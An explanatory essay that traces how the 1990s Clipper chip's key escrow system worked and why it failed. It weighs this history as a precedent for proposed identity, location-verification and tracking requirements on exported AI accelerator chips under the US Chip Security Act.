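# The Clipper chip and key escrow as a precedent for government access to AI chip identities

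## Key escrow in the 1990s and chip identity today

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip that the United States government proposed in 1993 for telephones and other communications equipment. It protected conversations from ordinary eavesdroppers, but two federal agencies each kept half of a copy of every chip's secret key so that investigators with legal authority could still listen in. Hardly anyone bought it. Three decades later, Clipper has become a standard reference for both sides of a dispute over AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, though the two sides draw opposite lessons from it. American companies design these chips and sell them around the world, and smugglers carry them into countries where US law restricts their sale. Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require some way of checking whether exported chips have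 been diverted. Another proposal would give each chip a hidden identity that a designated authority could reveal.

### Keys, escrow and lawful access

Encryption scrambles a message so that it looks like noise, and a key, in practice a long number, unscrambles it. For a telephone call, the two devices usually agree on a temporary key, called the session key, and discard it when the call ends. Anyone who has the session key can follow the call. Clipper's keys were 80 bits long, so anyone without the key would have to guess among 2^80 possibilities, or about 1.2 million billion billion.

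A court can order a telephone company to hand over the signal on a line, but the signal is useless to the police if the callers encrypt it. Lawful access means a government's legally authorised ability to obtain protected data. Engineers call it exceptional access when a system's designers must make special provision for it. Key escrow is one such provision. A third party keeps a copy of a decryption key, or several parties keep parts of it, and they release it only on a stated condition such as a court order. People have disputed the vocabulary from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, preferred "key surrender", which it thought more accurate. "Backdoor", meaning a built-in way round a system's protection, is just as contested, and people now argue over whether it fits the tracking of AI chips.

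The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, developed Clipper, and the Clinton administration announced it in April 1993. In February 1994 the government made the design a voluntary federal standard. The NSA kept the encryption method, called Skipjack, classified, so the wider research community could not examine it. Later in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to use the chip's encryption while leaving investigators with an escrowed key that did not work. Manufacturers and consumers showed little interest, the Department of Justice was the only significant buyer of Clipper telephones, and by about 1996 the project was defunct. Meanwhile, encryption software without escrow, such as PGP, was spreading over the internet. The government kept offering looser export rules to companies that would build key escrow into their products, with little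 success, and withdrew the Clipper standard in October 2015.

### How an AI chip can have an identity

Clipper used cryptography to keep things secret, whereas chip identity uses it to prove things with digital signatures. A device has a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key that anyone may have. The device uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since, but the public key does not help them forge a signature.

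An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models; the best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. The maker can put a unique private key into each chip at the factory, in circuitry that software cannot read out, and issue a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip can then produce attestations, which are signed statements about what the chip is, how its owner has configured it or what it is doing. A remote party can check these statements, and normally begins by sending a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have such keys, and a cloud customer can use them to confirm that a rented processor is genuine and properly configured before sending it confidential data.

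Ordinary attestations are a problem for some buyers because they can be linked to the same chip. All signatures from one chip verify against the same public key, so anyone who collects them can tell that a signature from March and one from June came from the same chip. With enough signatures, an observer could estimate how many chips a company runs and notice when it sells or rents some to others. A firm may well regard this information as a commercial secret, and a foreign government may consider its exposure a more serious concern.

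Group signatures, which cryptographers have had since the early 1990s, would let an AI chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Each chip in a large group has its own private key, but verifiers check all the signatures against one public key for the whole group. The usual design also includes an opening key, whose holder can work out which member of the group made any signature. This would give AI chips what can be called an openable identity. An opening authority, which might be one agency or several bodies that have to act together, could trace a signature to a particular chip. To identify the chip's owner, the authority would also need someone to have kept records of who bought which chip.

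This is a design proposal. No current law requires an AI chip identity that a government can open, and the Chip Security Act does not mention one.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips but has little means of knowing where a chip goes afterwards. The bill before Congress is meant to address this problem. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Department of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

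In a second stage, Commerce was to spend up to a year assessing additional mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what sort of computation a chip is performing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce judged any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years. A remote off switch is an obvious way to modify the functionality of a smuggled chip, so worries about a kill switch had some basis in the original text, though only as a subject for study.

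The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a much softer version on 26 March 2026, by 42 to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two texts and objected to most of the changes. Location verification became one of about four options from which Commerce would choose. The first deadline moved from 180 days to one year, and the assessment of stronger mechanisms from one year after enactment to two. The new text also says Commerce "may" impose the results of that assessment, where the earlier one said "shall". Rehman estimated that improved mechanisms might arrive four years after the law. Rehman also criticized the audit option because inspections would be "periodic" rather than random, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move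 chips beforehand.

Huizenga offered a further version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines a "chip security mechanism" as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one, and lists what may count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has approval to keep the chips;
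- periodic attestations by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted "landmark" server;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

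In this list, "attestation" instead means a company's statement about its stock, which need not involve cryptography. For American firms and their subsidiaries, it depends on continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The location check relies on physics as well as signatures. The landmark server, which is in a known place, times the chip's reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than that. The method can show that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it can't identify a street address.

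Under the June text, Commerce would report to Congress on suitable mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and issue final ones within a year. The committee's version had required those rules to include reports of failed checks and tampering, but under the June text they "may include" them. The requirements would cover chips for data centres abroad but not apply inside the United States. Commerce could waive them, after notifying Congress, if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and Commerce's other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

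The amendment deals with kill switches in a clause on how to interpret the law. Nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing ties a chip's operation to a permitted area). The same clause covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The June text also drops workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of things to study, a real retreat from May 2025. On its face, however, the clause removes a duty to require these mechanisms without forbidding Commerce to require them. Commerce also keeps whatever other powers it has under existing export-control law.

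Progress since then has come through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes it every year, it attracts measures that might not pass alone. In mid-July a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, *Tech* (2026), reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and the other restricting chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's embassy in Washington objected within days.

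Whether the location option would work was still disputed in the autumn. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, noted that by Foster's account Nvidia never put this in writing, and that the company did not respond to requests for comment.

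On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that leaders expected to release the package within days. As of 5 December the Chip Security Act is not law, and the final wording may differ from the June amendment. Although no statute yet requires it to, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would make "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

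### Reading, disabling, locating and identifying

Much of the dispute over these measures conflates four powers that a government might have over a chip in someone else's hands: reading the data that passes through it, disabling or slowing it, locating it, and identifying it. Identifying a chip means establishing which chip it is and, using sales records, whose it is.

| Power | Clipper | Chip Security Act | Openable identity (proposal) |
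|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Yes, its purpose | No, though the 2025 bill called for a study of workload checks | No |
| Disabling | No | Study only in the 2025 bill; no duty to require it in the June 2026 text | No |
| Locating | No | Yes, as one option | Only together with a location check |
| Identifying | Yes, as a step towards reading | Yes, through a register that Commerce may keep | Yes, its purpose |

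The harm an unauthorised person can do depends on which power they have. Someone who can read data can get a company's secrets, possibly including recordings made years earlier. Someone who can disable chips can stop a data centre. Someone who can only learn a chip's location or identity may gain information valuable to a competitor or a hostile state, but can't read the data or disable the chip.

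Locating, identifying and reading overlap, though. A location check does little against smuggling unless the inspector knows which chip replied, so in practice locating a chip also means identifying it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, combined the two when she said, in a remark that Faisal quotes, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Clipper linked identifying to reading, since each message carried the chip's serial number in encrypted form and investigators needed that number to find the right escrowed key. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a standing record of every covered chip with its location and current user. With that record, the government would have no hidden identities to open, and in that respect the openable design would give it less information than the bill allows it to collect.

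Clipper was a device for reading data, and it never disabled or located anything. Which of the four powers its failure bears on depends on why it failed. If it failed because the government sought access to people's conversations, the lesson may apply only to measures that expose data. The lesson could extend to chips that reveal only a location or a name if Clipper failed because any secret power held by one government attracts thieves, tempts its holders to misuse it and gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

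## How the Clipper chip and its two escrow agents worked

Several explanations of Clipper's failure turn on details of its design: which keys existed, where people kept them and who could bring them together. The telephones encrypted each call with a session key in the ordinary way, but each chip also sent a copy of that key down the line, locked so that only the government could get at it. This took two further kinds of key:

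- The unit key belonged to a single chip and never changed. The chip used it only to lock up session keys, never on the conversation itself.
- The family key was the same in every chip that had to work with the others. It locked the outside of the package in which the session key travelled.

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes in detail how the system worked in mid-1994. Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, reviewed it from outside. The paper lists the system's safeguards at length but does not assess how well they would work.

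### Programming the chips

VLSI Technology manufactured the first chips without keys, and Mykotronx then programmed each one with a 32-bit serial number, its unit key and the family key. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), a chip had to accept these values "once (and only once)" and keep them without external power, so that no owner could replace the unit key with one the government did not have.

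The chip also had to resist reverse engineering, because anyone who could read out its contents would obtain the unit key, the family key and the secret encryption method. The official notice of the standard, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), estimated that reverse engineering one version of the chip would take specialised laboratories one to four years and $1 million to $4 million. That would deter most criminals and competitors, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford it.

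The chips were programmed in a vault-like room of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Officers from both escrow agents had to be there throughout, and if one needed to step out, everybody left and the officers double-locked the door. Each agent brought a disk with a random seed, a string of bits it had generated beforehand on a personal computer, partly from the timing of an officer's keystrokes. The officers loaded both seeds into a workstation and typed in some arbitrary characters. The workstation used these inputs to produce a stream of unit keys, which neither agent could have predicted from its own seed. A programming device then wrote each unit key into a chip, at about 120 chips an hour.

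The first session was in October 1993. By March 1994, the agents held key parts for 17,000 chips, as Smid told industry representatives at a meeting (Oldehoeft, 1994, *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*).

### Splitting the unit key

People usually say that each agent held half of the key, but the "halves" were each as long as the key itself. The workstation split the key with an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits position by position. It gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. With 8 bits instead of 80, the calculation looks like this:

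```
First agent's component     10110010
Second agent's component    01101100
Unit key                    11011110
```

In the first position the bits are 1 and 0, which differ, so the key has a 1 there. In the third they are both 1, so the key has a 0. Taking the exclusive-or of the unit key and either component gives the other component.

Suppose someone steals the first component, 10110010, and wants to find the key. The second component would have to be 10110010 if the key were 00000000, and 01001101 if it were 11111111. Each of the 256 possible keys corresponds to exactly one second component. Since the second component is random, all 256 keys are equally likely, and the thief knows no more about the key than before the theft. The same is true for 80 bits, however much computing power the thief has. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements*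 (1994) states that knowing one component makes decryption no more feasible than knowing neither.

Giving each agent half of the key's digits would have been much less secure. An agent with the first four digits of the 8-bit key, 1101, would have only 16 possibilities left to try. An agent with 40 of the 80 bits in a Clipper key would have about 1.1 trillion, roughly 65,000 times fewer than the number of possible keys in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the weaker government cipher that Clipper's supporters hoped to improve on.

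NIST's standard required each component to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent", wording NIST added after a member of the public asked for it. But in the procedure that Denning and Smid describe, the workstation used the agents' seeds to generate the unit key and the first component, then calculated the second component from those two. This didn't help a thief who had only one component, because the two components were as random and unrelated as if they had been generated independently. However, one machine briefly held the complete key of every chip it programmed. The safeguards were the officers watching one another and a program that erased the key data afterwards.

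One commenter on the draft standard objected that the chip did not truly implement two-party control. Another pointed out that because the chip's memory locked after a single programming session, the second agent to enter a key component could read the first agent's and have both. NIST accepted that two-party control had not been one of the chip's original design criteria. It said it would rely on administrative controls and that later designs could add the feature.

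After splitting a key, the workstation encrypted both components with a second key and wrote them to floppy disks. The second key was built from two numbers, one supplied by each agent, so neither agent could read its own disk without the other's number. The workstation made four copies of each set. Two officers from each agent carried the copies back in numbered, tamper-evident packages and put them into safes at a main site and a backup site. Each safe required two people to open it.

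### What happened during a call

AT&T built the Clipper chip into its 3600 Telephone Security Device, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. To make a call private, a user pressed a button. The boxes at the two ends then settled on a session key by public-key agreement, a method that lets two devices calculate the same secret while exchanging only values that are safe for an eavesdropper to see. Each box passed the key to its Clipper chip, which had no part in choosing it. The chip then built the access field, officially called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).

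The access field was 128 bits long and had three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted under the sending chip's unit key | 80 bits | Lets someone with the unit key decrypt the call |
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Shows investigators which unit key to ask for |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or altered field |

The chip then encrypted all three parts together under the family key. If E_K(x) means x encrypted under key K, the access field was

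E_F( E_U(S), N, C )

where F is the family key, U the unit key, S the session key, N the serial number and C the checksum. The exact method was classified, but when a company put this general description to NIST, NIST confirmed it.

The outer layer hid the serial number from ordinary eavesdroppers but let investigators read it. The inner layer protected the session key even from someone who had the family key, which was much harder to keep secret than any one unit key because every chip contained it.

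The sending chip transmitted the access field and a starting value for the encryption at the start of the call. The receiving chip could not extract the session key from the field because it lacked the sender's unit key, but its own box had already worked out the session key. The receiving chip tested the field's checksum and would not take part in the call if the test failed. This stopped users from simply leaving the field out, but the checksum was only 16 bits long, short enough for Matt Blaze to find false fields that passed. After the test, the boxes digitized the callers' voices and encrypted them with Skipjack.

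Each telephone sent an access field made with its own chip's unit key. But both directions of the call used the same session key, so investigators needed only one telephone's unit key to hear both sides. NIST wrote this into the standard after a commenter on the draft asked for access to both sides of a live conversation. NIST explained that with two different session keys, officials could have decrypted only one side unless a court order covered both parties.

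### Opening a call under a wiretap

In May 1994, Jo Ann Harris, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, used an example to explain the procedure to a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Jo Ann Harris*, Harris, 1994). Drug Enforcement Administration agents are running a court-ordered wiretap when they come across communications they cannot understand. They pass the signal through a "decrypt processor", a personal computer with a special circuit board. It contains the family key, so it can decrypt the outer layer of the access field and display the chip's serial number.

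The investigators then send a request to both escrow agents. The request must identify the investigators' agency and the person making the certification, certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap, and state where that authority comes from and when it ends. It must also give the serial numbers of the Clipper chip and of the decrypt processor they will use.

At each escrow agent, two officers opened a safe, found the right disk and copied out the component for that one chip. In the 1994 system, four officers, two from each agent, then carried the disks by hand to the place where the investigators were listening. On arrival they checked that the decrypt processor was the one named in the request, and loaded the disks themselves. The processor decrypted the two components and combined them by exclusive-or to get the unit key. It could then use the unit key to recover the session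 key from each access field, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

Nobody in this process needed to see a key. Investigators could start recording the encrypted calls and their access fields before the machine had the keys, then decrypt them once the officers had come. From then on they could listen almost live. NIST planned to replace the floppy disks with encrypted electronic transmission, and aimed to have investigators decrypting calls within two hours of a valid request.

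When the surveillance ended, an investigator had to command the machine to erase the unit key, no later than the date the court order expired. The escrow agents then expected an authenticated confirmation that the key was gone. If none came within a set period, they would alert the Justice Department, which would investigate. This interim system relied on the investigator to erase the key, although the officers typed the expiry date into the machine when they loaded the keys. Denning and Smid wrote that the later version would delete keys automatically.

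Only procedures enforced the time limit, since a chip kept its unit key for life. Anyone who retained a copy of the key after the court order expired could decrypt the chip's later calls, and any recorded calls from before the wiretap. A company pointed this out in its comments on the draft standard and said a technical fix was possible. NIST answered that the procedures for controlling unit keys were outside the scope of the standard, and that future chips could have technical controls that the first one lacked.

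### The agents and their rules

On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two escrow agents. Harris told the senators that the Justice Department had looked for bodies that had experience with sensitive material, computers and communications, could answer requests at any hour, and would seem reliable to the public. She stressed that the Treasury division was not part of any of the Treasury's law enforcement agencies, and said the department had chosen two executive agencies to get the system running. Both agents answered to the same President as the investigators, so although a burglar or a corrupt employee would have had to get into two organisations, an instruction from the top of the government could have reached both. By June the Vice President had asked for a review of other possible agents.

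On the same day, the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) established three sets of rules for releasing keys, covering federal criminal wiretaps, state and local wiretaps, and foreign intelligence surveillance. The rules limited what the escrow agents could do and left them very little to decide. An agent that received a proper certification "shall release" its component, and it did not have to see the court order. In a federal criminal case, the investigating agency could make the certification itself. A government lawyer had to confirm it, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable", so an agent could release its component before receiving the lawyer's confirmation.

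No judge separately reviewed the release of a key. Harris defended this by arguing that a court had already authorised the wiretap, and that existing law allowed investigators to decode whatever they lawfully intercepted. On this view, the escrow agents' job was to keep keys from people without a wiretap order, not to judge the merits of the order.

The rules were looser for the states. Thirty-seven states then had laws permitting their own wiretaps, and a state's request had to come from the principal prosecutor of the state or of a county or other subdivision. The rules said the Justice Department "shall" check in federal cases that investigators had the authority they claimed and had given up the key on time, but only that it "may" inquire in state cases. Federal prosecutors had to report any use of escrowed keys to the office that compiles wiretap statistics, while for state prosecutors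 this was optional. In foreign intelligence cases, the reports went to the intelligence committees of Congress.

All three sets of rules ended by stating that they created no substantive rights and that a breach of them was no ground for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a trial. If an escrow agent released a key on a defective request, a defendant whose wiretap was otherwise lawful could not use that mistake to keep the recordings out of court. The rules were the Justice Department's own, not an act of Congress, so a later Attorney General could have rewritten them.

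Two "family key agents" each generated one component of the family key and stored copies in safes at their own sites. They never held parts of unit keys, and the escrow agents never had the family key because they didn't need to open access fields. When programming began, one copy of each family key component went to the programming facility by overnight mail and an officer brought another. The officers put the disks into a locked box inside the facility's double-locked safe, handed control of the box to a representative of the facility and left. These controls were looser than those for unit keys, and someone with only the family key could do less, because it revealed serial numbers but could not decrypt conversations.

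NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The running costs would come to about $940 a year for each of the 17,000 chips with keys in escrow in March 1994. That figure would have fallen quickly if Clipper had sold well, since much of the expense was for safes, secure rooms and staff that the system needed regardless of the number of chips. Oldehoeft reports June 1994 estimates of about $15 for the chip itself, in lots of 10,000, and about $90 for Capstone, a more capable version for computers. Denning and Smid wrote in September 1994 that the agents had not yet released any operational keys.

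### The secrecy of Skipjack

Only a cipher's keys must be secret. Cryptographers generally prefer to publish the method so that others can search it for weaknesses, and the method of DES was public. The NSA classified Skipjack as secret, and NIST told critics of the draft standard that this was "essential to the effectiveness of the key escrow solution". If the method were public, any manufacturer could use it in a product without an access field, giving customers a strong NSA cipher and investigators no way to decrypt their communications. Someone who also learned the family key and how to build access fields could make devices that worked with genuine Clipper telephones but gave investigators nothing useful.

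Keeping Skipjack secret also burdened the computer industry. Programmers can take software apart and change it, so Skipjack had to stay inside tamper-resistant hardware. NIST invited software companies to help it find an alternative to hardware, but acknowledged that secure software versions of escrow had been difficult to devise.

The government needed another way to persuade buyers that the cipher was sound and that the NSA had not built in a hidden weakness. The President had promised that respected outside experts would examine it and report publicly. NIST invited eleven people, and six declined. The other five met for three days in June 1993 and three more in July, and worked on individual tasks in between. They included Denning and David Maher of AT&T, who was working on the company's Clipper telephone at the time.

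The panel reported favourable findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). It first considered an attacker who tries every key. One processor of a Cray supercomputer could test about 89,000 keys a second and would need more than 400 billion years to try them all. A purpose-built machine with 1.2 billion one-dollar chips might do it in a year. To estimate how long Skipjack would stay safe from this attack, the panel compared it with DES, which had 56-bit keys and which nobody had yet shown they could break. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so Skipjack's 24 extra bits gave it about 16.8 million times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for Skipjack to become as cheap to break as DES was in 1993.

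An attacker might also find a shortcut, a flaw in the method that makes it unnecessary to try every key. To look for one, the panel members ran statistical tests at the NSA and found that Skipjack's output looked random and showed no correlation with the key or the original message. They tested two keys they suspected might be weak, one all zeros and one all ones, and found that neither was. They also studied whether the cipher's structure made it vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, which compares pairs of messages with a known difference and tracks how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. They concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut. They added that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the method secret, since their analysis had assumed that an attacker knew it. They still agreed that the government should keep the method classified, to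 protect escrow and to avoid revealing design techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified information.

Brickell and colleagues acknowledged how much their review relied on what the NSA told them. A full evaluation would have taken many years, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and also ran tests of their own. They questioned its designer and the head of the NSA's evaluation team, who told them that dozens of people had tried to break it. Nobody outside could repeat any of these tests. The panel also postponed its evaluation of the whole system because the escrow arrangements were still being designed. Its report was therefore fairly good evidence that the cipher was strong, but it didn't show that the escrow agents would keep the keys safe.

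Outsiders could check the panel's work after 24 June 1998, when the government declassified Skipjack. The cipher scrambles each 64-bit block of data in 32 rounds, and analysts usually begin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Within a day, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had an attack on a 16-round version. Within months, they and Alex Biryukov had extended the attack to 31 rounds using impossible differentials, a technique related to the one the panel had considered. They looked for differences that the cipher could never produce and discarded any key that would have produced one. The 31-round attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, so it posed no practical threat to calls, but it left Skipjack with a thin security margin of one round.

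The full 32-round Skipjack cipher is not known to have been broken. A 2002 claim to have done so did not hold up, and a 2009 paper co-written by the researcher who made it stated that no such attack was known. The panel had been right that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy. The escrow system still needed the cipher to stay secret, because once it was published anyone could write Skipjack in software and leave out the access field, but the Clipper project was already defunct by then.

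## The case for building in lawful access

Clipper's designers accepted the safes, couriers and classified circuitry because they expected encryption to end court-ordered wiretapping. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who had served on the Skipjack review panel, was a leading academic supporter. In 1993 she warned that communications systems without provision for court-ordered intercepts would become "sanctuaries for criminality". Two years later she called it "a much safer bet" to build the capability in and govern it with "good procedural checks and laws". Elon University records both quotations.

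Supporters of the Chip Security Act reason similarly, though they want a narrower capability. They argue that enforcement from outside is failing, so they would build a check into the chips and rely on rules to limit its use.

### Clipper as a compromise

Denning (1994), in *Encryption and Law Enforcement*, described how encryption that protects information from illegal access can also interfere with lawful interception. Denning (1995), in *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway*, narrowed the problem by separating secrecy from authentication. Encryption for secrecy can hide a crime, but digital signatures and other forms of authentication help investigators by showing where evidence came from and that nobody has altered it. The government therefore needed a safeguard only for encryption used for secrecy, and Clipper's escrow agents held no copies of anyone's signing keys.

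Denning also argued that Clipper left users better off. If the government had published a strong cipher with no means of access, she wrote, criminals would almost certainly have used it, and officials considered that unacceptable. On this view, the realistic alternative to Clipper was the weaker DES rather than an equally strong cipher without escrow. The comparison favours Clipper for anyone who would otherwise have used DES, but the argument is weaker for people who were willing to install free software. PGP already offered strong encryption for email and files, and by 1996 Denning noted that free programs could turn an ordinary computer into a secure telephone.

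Clipper was voluntary, and DES remained an approved standard. The Clipper standard's main legal effect was to let government agencies specify escrowed encryption in their purchases without first obtaining a waiver from the DES requirements. When NIST announced the standard in February 1994, its deputy director, Raymond Kammer, admitted that the "vast majority" of public comments had been negative, but said many came from people who misunderstood or doubted the promise that it would stay voluntary. The NSA's chief legal counsel, Stewart Baker, defended Clipper in the June 1994 *Wired* essay "Don't Worry Be Happy", which MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) listed as course reading.

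Denning judged that the risk of anyone compromising or misusing keys would be "negligible", because each key was divided between two agencies and protected by safeguards that she compared to those for some of the country's most sensitive information. She concluded that escrow would make encryption less effective at concealing crime but no less effective at preventing it. She knew the design well, but she was making a forecast about a system that had hardly operated.

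Critics asked why a criminal would choose a telephone that the police could tap. Denning conceded that criminals might not choose one, but thought the market could make escrow hard to avoid. Companies might want escrow to recover their own data, manufacturers might adopt it to qualify for easier export, and large government orders would encourage others to buy compatible equipment. Criminals might then use escrowed products because those were the products that shops sold and that the people they needed to talk to owned.

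That answer depended on widespread adoption, and by 1996 Denning was considering what to do if it didn't happen. In *The future of cryptography*, Denning (1996) suggested that the government might license encryption products if encryption began to seriously undermine policing. It would then be illegal to make, distribute, import or export unlicensed products, although individuals could still write their own for personal or educational use. She accepted that criminals could get round such a law, but argued that it would still make strong encryption without government access considerably harder to obtain. Denning, Clipper's leading academic defender, therefore preferred the voluntary approach that officials had stressed, but might give it up.

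### What Denning changed her mind about

Everyone in this debate lacked evidence about actual cases. When Denning defended an earlier FBI wiretapping proposal, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, complained in 1993 that she did not name "a single case" in which the new telephone technology had caused an investigation or prosecution to fail. In 1997 Denning and William Baugh, a vice president of the defence contractor SAIC, looked for such cases by sending a questionnaire to investigators and computer forensics specialists and asking the FBI for figures.

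Denning and Baugh told a Senate subcommittee in September 1997 that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they had heard about (*Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1997). Some suspects handed over the key. In other cases, investigators found it on a disk, guessed the password or exploited a flaw elsewhere in the software, or prosecutors won a conviction on other evidence. One data-recovery company said it could get into 80 to 85 per cent of the files protected by mass-market programs. The FBI's director had testified that encryption frustrated 5 wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Investigators did fail in some cases, including two thefts of intellectual property and a counterfeiting case, and some successes took months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

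Denning and Baugh sent their questionnaire through professional mailing lists, so the replies were not a representative sample, and the survey did not cover classified intelligence work. They also expected the success rate to fall as manufacturers put stronger encryption into ordinary products. They estimated that 500 to 1,000 computer forensics cases worldwide involved encryption, and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 per cent a year. Still, a supporter of escrow had surveyed the people most likely to report the problem and found that most of them were coping.

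Denning lost confidence that the need was pressing enough to justify controls, but she did not withdraw her judgement that the escrow system itself was safe. In June 1997, before the study came out, she denied in *Declaration on Encryption Policy* (Denning, 1997) that she was switching sides. She opposed compulsory key recovery inside the United States and said that criminals' current use of encryption didn't justify it. She still thought Clipper had offered "an extremely high level of security", but acknowledged that it was expensive, had no public-domain software version and did nothing for businesses that lost their keys. By the end of July, the survey had led her to step back from advocating controls on the spread of strong encryption, according to *Encryption expert revises views* (Garfinkel, 1997). She told Garfinkel that she was "in a greater state of questioning" than before and had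 no position on what to do.

### Smuggled chips and paper controls

Supporters of chip tracking can point to harm that has already happened. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, campaigns for the Chip Security Act. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025 together, with roughly the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

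These totals come from statistical models and are very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, said that indictments and journalists' investigations had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half goes undetected, and ten times if 90 per cent does.

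The existence of AI chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted his remark with reports that vendors were openly selling restricted chips in Shenzhen and that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China within three months. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

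Export controls rely mainly on documents and promises, and a dishonest buyer of AI chips has several chances to evade them. American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but other firms manufacture them outside the United States. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that in a typical scheme, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The paperwork for the first sale may be accurate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls for the Commerce Department, catches smugglers through tips, trade data and overseas visits, but it has few staff for a worldwide market. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, has said he fears these cases are "just the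 tip of the iceberg".

The main attraction of a location check is that it would continue after the sale. It also looks cheap compared with the trade it is meant to catch. Transformer cites an estimate from Grunewald's institute that the check would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million for a firmware update.

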